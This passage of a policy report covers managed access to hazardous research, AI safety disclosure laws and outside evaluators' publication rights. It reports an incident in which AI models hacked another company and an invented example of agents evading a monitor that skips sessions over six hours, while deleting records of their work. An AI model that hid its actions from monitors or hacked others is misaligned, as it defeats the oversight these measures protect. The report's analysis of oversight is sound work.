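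The team then followed responsible disclosure, as Google DeepMind's researchers had with the flaw in ChatGPT. In about July 2024, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA manufacturers that now has more than 40 members, about the finding and where to get the updated software. The first public version, a preprint called *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, came out in December, so members had about five months to update before then.

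According to Wittmann, the first repairs took a week or two, but deciding what to publish took one and a half to two years. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave conflicting advice. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to give attackers as little as possible.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the authors, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that reviewers' opinions depended heavily on how much risk each could tolerate. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because authors tend to remove information until every reviewer is satisfied. But when the team submitted its manuscript to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had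 withheld, so no single public text could satisfy both groups.

### What the authors restricted

Tessa Alexanian, another author, said in the podcast that they sorted the material by asking what somebody might do with each item and whether publishing it would make that easier. An attacker with enough skill could already use the same open-source AI tools, so some details added little danger. The authors therefore included in the Science paper a good deal of information that they had left out of the preprint. They divided the rest into three groups.

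| Material | Who can see it | What the authors thought an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, the repair and the overall results | Everyone | Little |
| The redesigned protein sequences | Approved applicants | Perhaps some saving of work |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught | Approved applicants | A larger saving |
| The code | Approved applicants | The whole process, ready to use |

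These are judgements, and no one can easily test them. As Diggans told the workshop, researchers cannot make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would be good weapons.

### Applying for access

The organisation in Geneva is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, launched it as an independent body in February 2024 (NTI, 2024).

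Suppose Leila writes screening software for a small company and wants to test it on the redesigned sequences. Under the process described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, she tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. If it approves her, she signs an agreement written for her type of use, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives the data.

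Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, says most applicants with a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it. The organisation tries to define what would rule a person out, instead of setting strict requirements for everyone. If it refuses Leila, it will send her its reasons and invite her to reply if she thinks they are wrong.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently. Microsoft copied the idea from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over. IBBIS can declassify material "when risks subside," but Microsoft's account gives no date or test for this, so an outsider would struggle to show that IBBIS had kept something restricted for too long.

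### The bird-flu papers

The US government had wanted an arrangement like this in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads among humans, so the experiments suggested that the virus could become able to spread between people.

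Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish both without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no legal power over publication, and the government passed on its advice as a request that the journals could refuse.

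The board did not want to hide the details from everyone, since flu researchers and the health officials who track the virus could have used them. The NIH (2011), the US agency that had paid for the research, said the government was "working to establish a mechanism" for giving the details to people with a legitimate need. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal would probably comply if the government created such a system.

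No one set up the system for sharing the redacted details. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The researchers revised their papers, and in March the board reversed its advice. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, it did so because it had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first appeared, and because redaction had proved unworkable. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said there "wasn't a good international mechanism" for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Nature published its paper in May and Science followed in June.

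Another member, Michael Osterholm, accused the NIH of "kicking the can down the road" instead of deciding how to handle such research. The agency replied that it was still working on a secure channel, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Thirteen years later, Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, told the National Academies workshop that journals still "don't really have a good general solution."

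### Why it worked in 2025

The 2025 arrangement met Alberts's condition. When the paper appeared, IBBIS already had the material, the money and a procedure for applicants. It also belonged to no government, whereas in 2012 a scientist in Indonesia or Egypt would have had to ask for the bird-flu details through a channel designed by the United States, even though the virus was circulating in their own country.

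Microsoft and its partners also had an easier problem than the bird-flu researchers. They could state their conclusion without publishing the sequences or the code, while the bird-flu researchers' most important result was which changes to the virus mattered. The software makers had fixed their products before the paper came out, but nobody could protect the world's population against a new flu.

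The number of people with a good reason to see the details probably differed greatly too. Perhaps a few hundred people build or study DNA screening software. Public health laboratories in dozens of countries might have wanted to check bird samples against the bird-flu results, and some would have needed an answer within days. A committee that can vet Leila in a month could still be too slow for those laboratories.

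*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this worry about a separate proposal to restrict biological data, which might have covered much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued at the workshop that barriers had already done harm with bird flu. She said scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 virus now infecting cows because it has been so hard to study.

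### Leila and the professor

IBBIS asks for an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. A professor at a famous university can meet this requirement with a university email address. If Leila leaves her company to write free screening software at home, she will have to persuade the committee that she is serious, even though her work may be more useful than the professor's.

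NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* covers access to the tools themselves. Its two main principles are fair access and matching the restrictions to the risk. Vinson suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help write the rules. IBBIS's written reasons for refusal also help, because Leila can correct a misunderstanding, but her reply goes back to the organisation that turned her down.

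As of early December 2026, IBBIS appears not to have published how many people have applied or been approved. Totals by country and type of employer would show whether people like Leila are approved, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

Tiered access also favours authors at established institutions. Microsoft could pay for permanent custody, but Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the workshop that independent academics and small start-ups could not afford to set up such systems and would need help from governments.

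Authors can share the cost by using the same custodian. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues placed the restricted data from a second study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, with IBBIS. Most of them also wrote the first paper, so it is too early to say whether the scheme will work for a laboratory unconnected to Microsoft.

### Checking a result behind a gate

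Scientists normally trust a result more if others can repeat it, but Horvitz told The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the team wanted to keep bad actors from replicating the work. Under Microsoft's approach, approved researchers can still repeat and extend it. That is much better than deleting the details, since one of them could run the code and find a mistake in it.

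She might have trouble proving the mistake to anyone else. If it involved particular sequences, her agreement could stop her from publishing them, and readers would have to choose between her word and the authors'. She would also have got the data from IBBIS, whose technical lead helped write the paper and whose scheme Microsoft pays for. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would turn away a critic, but a committee with no ties to the authors would be easier to trust on this.

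Peer reviewers face the same difficulty before publication. Horvitz says that Science accepted the access scheme after its reviewers asked for more detail, but he does not say whether the reviewers examined the restricted material. A journal could require its reviewers to examine such material by making them the first approved applicants.

Researchers can sometimes test a hazardous claim without the hazardous material. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. Others could repeat such a study without going through IBBIS. Three of this study's eleven authors had also worked on the *Science* paper, so it was not a fully independent check.

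Each approval also creates another copy of the data that could leak. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, told the workshop about an article he and his colleagues wrote about using AI to design toxic molecules. Despite efforts to censor it, the article was put online by mistake and stayed freely available for a month. People who wanted to misuse the technology later contacted him, and he refused to help. Under an agreement like Leila's, IBBIS would have grounds to act against her if she leaked the data, but it could not get the data back.

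### Findings with commercial value

Microsoft built its process from open-source tools, so the restricted code probably contained little that a competitor would pay for. Google DeepMind had more to lose by releasing the code for AlphaFold 3, its protein-prediction system. Nature published the paper without the code, which one reviewer had repeatedly requested but not received. Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to give biosecurity as a reason for publishing without it. A critic writing in Undark found that concern understandable but argued that journals should not make exceptions for large companies.

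Vinson told the workshop that journals often reject intellectual property as a reason for withholding data or code. They usually get the data even when the code stays proprietary. Editors consider exceptions for biosecurity separately, case by case. A company that wants to protect a product therefore has a reason to describe its concern as biosecurity.

A custodian like IBBIS could have let the reviewer inspect AlphaFold 3's code under a confidentiality agreement while the code remained a trade secret. Such a custodian would be much less suited to deciding who else should see the code. A biosecurity committee should approve a scientist at a rival drug company, because she has a legitimate research purpose and poses no special danger, but the developer wants to keep competitors like her out. Declassification would cause a similar dispute, because a secret can remain valuable to its owner long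 after any danger has passed.

The custodian could still help separate safety motives from commercial ones. If a company says that its code is too dangerous to publish, a journal could ask it to place the code with IBBIS and let the committee assess the danger. A company with a real safety concern would lose little by agreeing. If the committee found no hazard, the company would have to justify withholding the code on commercial grounds, which editors often reject.

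## Laws and official codes that require publication and allow redaction

A journal can reject a paper that withholds too much, but it can't make a company publish one. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each major new model. Developers may redact passages from these documents.

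### Which developers SB 53 covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bases its definitions on computing power and revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

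Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, but the statute's penalties apply only to large developers.

The threshold measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one above the threshold does not have to publish a report on it. Outsiders would have trouble checking the figure, since training compute is among the things companies disclose least. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

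Releasing a model to a few selected partners counts as deployment unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that releases a frontier model only to security firms for work on their own software must therefore publish a report. If the company doesn't release the model to anyone outside, it doesn't have to publish one.

### What they must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

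The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels that would cause concern, the safeguards for each, the review before a release, the use of outside evaluators, and the protection of unreleased model weights. The company chooses the levels and safeguards itself, but it must then comply with what it has written. Breaking these commitments can now lead directly to a penalty, whereas before SB 53 it was mainly a matter for consumer law.

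Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make an important change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a company can work for up to a month under rules the public has not seen.

The report on a new model must give its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put this information in a system card and publish it on the day of release, as Google did for the general release of Gemini 4 Argon.

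Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### One sentence and its redactions

A developer may redact its framework or report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

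Suppose a developer's framework contains this invented sentence:

> We will not release a model that breaks into our test network in more than 6 of 20 attempts after we train it for two weeks on attack records from our Dublin data centre.

The developer could reasonably argue for removing the end of the sentence. It may have spent a lot of money working out how to bring out a model's hacking skills, and rivals would like to copy the method. The location of the attack records would also help a thief. The published sentence could stop after "attempts", with a mark showing the omission. A note, which would not have to mention Dublin, would explain that the missing words describe how the developer prepares the model, and that it removed them to protect a trade secret and its cybersecurity.

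The developer would find it harder to justify removing "6 of 20", because rivals could not copy it as a method and it would be of little use to an attacker. But suppose the developer removes everything after "a model that", citing public safety, and then releases a new model that breaks in 9 times out of 20. Readers could see that the developer broke its own rule only if the 6 were public and the report on the new model gave the 9. The developer has to publish only a summary of its results, and may redact that summary on the same grounds.

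The developer must comply with the whole framework, including the redacted words. California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for penalties under SB 53, could demand the original and compare it with the test records. But no official approves redactions in advance, and developers do not have to file the originals with anyone. If the five-year retention period runs from publication, a developer that published the sentence in February 2027 could delete the redacted part in February 2032.

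Employees are better placed to notice a violation, because someone on the testing team would know both the limit and the test score. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general that they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Releasing the model would be a clear violation. Excessive redaction is less clearly a violation because the statute doesn't list it separately. The attorney general would have to argue that a document with unjustified gaps doesn't comply.

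A developer can also avoid redactions by writing less. "We assess each model's hacking ability before release" contains nothing worth removing, so anyone who counted redactions would rank a developer that wrote only this as more open than the one that printed "6 of 20" and hid the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

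### Complaints and an investigation

Nobody appears to have published a count of redactions from the law's first year. The public complaints have been about whether a developer kept its promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, the model had reached that level of risk, but OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards.

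OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it had tried to clarify that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

Both sides in this dispute were arguing about public text, so the dispute did not depend on redaction. If a developer can decide what its own rule means when applying it, the rule does little to restrain the developer. A court would not have to accept the developer's reading. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply.

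In September, the Midas Project complained again, claiming that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of breach is easier to prove because readers can check whether the document was published.

California is investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. A subpoena lets officials demand documents that the public cannot see.

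SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, but the definition covers only deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model could break into another company's computers and do $900 million of damage without meeting the definition.

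OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the hack it called for the law to be stricter. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. It could serve the public too, so OpenAI's motive is a poor reason to reject its proposal.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the law had no "systematic way to verify compliance" and predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The 2026 cases fit that prediction, since they began with a watchdog's complaints and a widely known hack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used as a basis for the law, had recommended "trust but verify," but California has so far provided more for trust than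 for verification.

### The European code

In the European Union, officials receive the full documents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* (risks of large-scale harm) of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

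A signatory must give its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework. The full report on a model is due by the time the model goes on sale. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. It may redact the report only if national security law requires it to.

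Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a model meets the code's test for being as safe as an existing one, they don't have to publish a summary of its report.

Under this code, the AI Office would read the whole invented sentence, including the two weeks of training and the data centre in Dublin. If it also received the test results, an official could compare the 9 with the 6 without waiting for a whistleblower. A member of the public might learn from the summary only that the developer tests for hacking. The summary would not have to show where the number had been removed or explain why. "Sensitive commercial information" is also broader than trade secrets, and could include a launch plan that will soon be public.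 However, developers covered by California's SB 53 must publish their frameworks, and Europeans can read those versions.

Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies record technical details about a model in a standard form, give part of it to businesses that build on the model, and supply other parts to the AI Office on request. This chapter applies to all general-purpose models, whereas the safety chapter applies only to what the Commission describes as a small number of providers.

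Article 78 of the AI Act requires the officials who receive this information to protect trade secrets and source code, request only what they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The article refers to exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which include revealing misconduct to protect the public interest.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show compliance another way.

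The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than a California penalty. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing the code could reduce a later fine.

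### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer as SB 53, and its redaction rule is nearly word for word the same. The two laws differ mainly in supervision.

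| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State's first annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

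The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical. New York's wording is slightly stricter, however, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. A general statement such as "We assess each model's hacking ability before release" would be harder to defend there.

New York's office may also consider adding reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act mentions sending frameworks to the office as a possible requirement. If the office demanded unredacted frameworks, New York would move closer to the European arrangement. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add publication duties.

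Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the New York office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such list, so people there may have to guess whether a company that published nothing broke the law or was never covered by it. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

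### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can describe how they follow it in reports they file with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

The OECD publishes the Hiroshima reports in full and "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. It tells companies to leave out confidential information, so the reports do not show where anything was omitted, and readers cannot tell how much is missing.

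The answers vary in how much they disclose, and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is among the fuller ones. Microsoft names the three dangerous capabilities it tracks and commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. It explains that one AI system plays a hostile user, a second grades the replies, and staff compare those grades with human experts' grades. It also reports that in 2024 it began testing whether its systems produce election information or reproduce protected material such as song lyrics.

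Other answers are much less informative. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, Microsoft answered "yes". It said it engages third-party evaluators with special knowledge of particular risks, but did not name any or report what they found. Readers learn a good deal about the company's methods from these answers, but a rival could not tell whether Microsoft had ever paused a model under its promise.

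Some companies reuse documents they have already published. OpenAI's first answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) restates the company's safety framework, and Anthropic's corresponding answer, in its 2025 report of the same title, opens by referring readers elsewhere. Reuse saves work and keeps a company's statements consistent, but readers who already know the frameworks learn little from it.

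An OECD analysis found that the first 20 reports differed widely. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, attributes this partly to the form's lack of structure. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that companies benefited from the exercise, but its flexibility made the reports hard to compare and their purpose and audience unclear.

The OECD released a more structured version of the form in May 2026, with different questions for companies that build models and those that use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026), which encouraged them to file by 1 September. By 19 November only about 20 of them appeared in the list of 2026 reports, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Amazon or Mistral AI. The September date was not binding, and companies may file at any time. The OECD's public lists make it easy to see who has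 yet to keep the pledge.

### The secret federal framework

In all these arrangements, the authorities publish the rules but companies withhold some of their answers. The US federal government, however, has kept its own rules secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

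The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

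The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing. That conclusion rests partly on an inference that OpenAI was under pressure, and OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons. But OpenAI had planned an open launch and had just seen what happened to a competitor. The request is hard to call voluntary because the people making it had recently shown what they could do without consent.

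*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October by Adam Conner, who also wrote that article, lists what the public still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and who has access to it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Suppose the government reviews equally capable models from two companies and lets one launch after a week but holds the other back for two months. There may be a good reason, such as weaker safeguards in the second model. If the criteria were published, the second company could argue that it had met them. Without published criteria, neither the company nor the public can tell whether the delay reflects caution or favouritism. The company may also be reluctant to complain, because it will need approval for its next model.

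The government has a case for keeping its test questions secret, but not the whole framework. If it published the exact questions it uses to test whether models help with biological weapons, it would show attackers what it considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass. It could still publish which models are covered, who decides, how long a review may take and how to appeal. Under SB 53, companies are already expected to separate sensitive details from the rest in this way, and to give reasons for their redactions.

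Federal secrecy also affects the state laws. A developer may redact a California report to protect national security or comply with federal law. If the government classified the results of its tests, the developer could lawfully leave them out, and might not be able to say much about why.

### Trade secrets

Developers have objected that disclosure laws force them to give away trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI made this argument in a lawsuit over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 has no general exemption for trade secrets.

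The objection is much weaker against SB 53. Developers do not have to publish model weights, source code or training data. Customers will know a new model's release date and languages anyway. The most valuable information in a framework is likely to be a testing method, such as the two weeks of training in the invented sentence, and the law lets the developer redact it. State officials must also leave trade secrets out of their annual summaries of incidents.

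The developer makes the initial decision about what to redact, so if the attorney general later calls a redaction unnecessary, the secret stays hidden while they argue. The rule favours secrecy in doubtful cases. This is sensible to a point, because California could order a developer to restore a redacted passage, but disclosing a secret to competitors can't be undone.

European companies and their American rivals have a better reason to worry about the AI Office, because it holds unredacted reports from many of them. A single theft could expose several companies' methods. California avoids this risk by leaving the unredacted reports with the developers, so its officials normally read no more than the public does.

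The exemptions in SB 53 could also let developers withhold too much. A developer could argue that a bad safety result is a trade secret because competitors would use it in their advertising. Even when a trade secret is real, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to weigh it against the public's interest in knowing about a danger, and its redaction rule treats public safety only as a reason to remove information.

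Officials could test how developers use the exemptions without publishing any secrets. Each year, an official could pick 20 of a developer's redactions at random, read the originals, and announce how many were justified. If a tenth of the developer's redactions were improper, the official would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The originals should still exist because of the five-year rule. New York's new office could consider requiring developers to supply them, while California would probably need to change its law to make such checks routine.

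## What outside evaluators may publish

An *outside evaluator* is an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its practices. Evaluators often see material that developers redact from their public documents, but their contracts limit what they can pass on. Reuters reported on 13 October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared losing trade secrets.

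A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence." Much of the dispute has been about the evidence behind such findings, which a company could remove and still meet Amodei's standard.

### Amodei's offer of access

On 12 September, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. He asked every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, as a possible evaluator. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement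 whether or not other companies joined.

An evaluator inside a company could find out whether the company is still spending enough on safety, for example by noticing that staff had skipped some of the planned tests. In Askell and colleagues' cooperation game, this is what a rival most needs to know.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI told Herrera that developers had discussed such evaluators for years but faced four obstacles: finding a neutral third party, defining what the evaluators would do, deciding when the work would begin, and settling the details with regulators. A company acting alone can define the work and set a start date, but it has more trouble ensuring neutrality, because an evaluator it chose may want to be chosen again.

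Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, but the access can still be useful, since an evaluator that is asked to leave can publish what it has already seen if its contract allows this.

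### The negotiations in October

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The companies were also considering ways to stop leaks by evaluators working in their offices, such as having employees observe them and banning them from working at two companies at once. Both measures would make leaks less likely, but an employee might be less willing to tell an evaluator about a skipped test with a colleague listening. And if the ban applied to whole organisations, very few qualified evaluators would be left for each company.

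A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The two sides then argue over that information, and the company redacts it.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with, until they understand its models better. New evaluators make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those without having to approve the report. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

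Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. The company wrote that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

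Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both reports are accurate, but a reader of only one would have a poor idea of how freely METR could publish.

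Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could apparently fulfil it even if its contract with them let it block the publication of every report.

### One finding under four contracts

Suppose a developer has written in a public report that its monitoring software catches most attempts by its AI agents to delete records of their work. An evaluator stages 50 such attempts inside the company and drafts this invented sentence:

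> The monitor missed 31 of 50 attempts because it skips sessions longer than six hours. The developer uses those sessions to train its next model on simulated companies.

The sentence contains an embarrassing number, an exploitable flaw, and a training method that rivals do not know about. The contract might give the developer one of four rights over the sentence. Under all four, the developer first checks the draft for factual errors. It finds that the evaluator mistakenly switched off the monitor during two of the missed attempts, so the correct figure is 29 of 48.

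| The developer's right | What the public reads | When |
|---|---|---|
| To correct factual errors | The number, the flaw and the training method | After two weeks |
| To delay the report | The number, the flaw and the training method | After 60 days |
| To remove listed secrets | The number, with a mark where the developer removed the rest | After two weeks |
| To veto the report | Nothing | Never |

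The accuracy check improves the report, and the public still learns that the developer's claim was wrong. But anyone who had hijacked one of the agents would learn to keep it running for more than six hours. A careful evaluator would leave out the six-hour figure, and probably the training method too, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator to do so.

A 60-day delay lets the developer close the six-hour gap before publication. It does little to protect the training method, which rivals can copy just as easily on day 60. If the developer releases its next model on day 20, customers will use it for 40 days without knowing that the monitor misses most attempts.

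Removing listed secrets suits this case best, as long as both sides agreed on a sensible list before the evaluator started. A list covering "training methods and unrepaired security flaws" leaves the number in. If the list also covers "internal performance data," the developer can remove the number, and readers may learn only that the monitor sometimes fails.

If a developer vetoes a report, its own claim remains the only public account. Veto power also makes favourable reports less informative. If a developer commissions ten evaluations, receives six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones, and blocks those four, readers will see only the favourable reports. An evaluator that expects a veto might also soften its draft to get something published.

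The contract can also let the evaluator describe what the developer removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it. If the developer may remove any non-public information, the report might read, "The monitor missed most of the attempts we staged. The developer removed the figures and the cause, which were important to our conclusion." This is much less useful than the original sentence, but it still contradicts the developer's claim.

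METR has done similar work on real monitoring systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. METR published accounts of both exercises, each of which found new vulnerabilities.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

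METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

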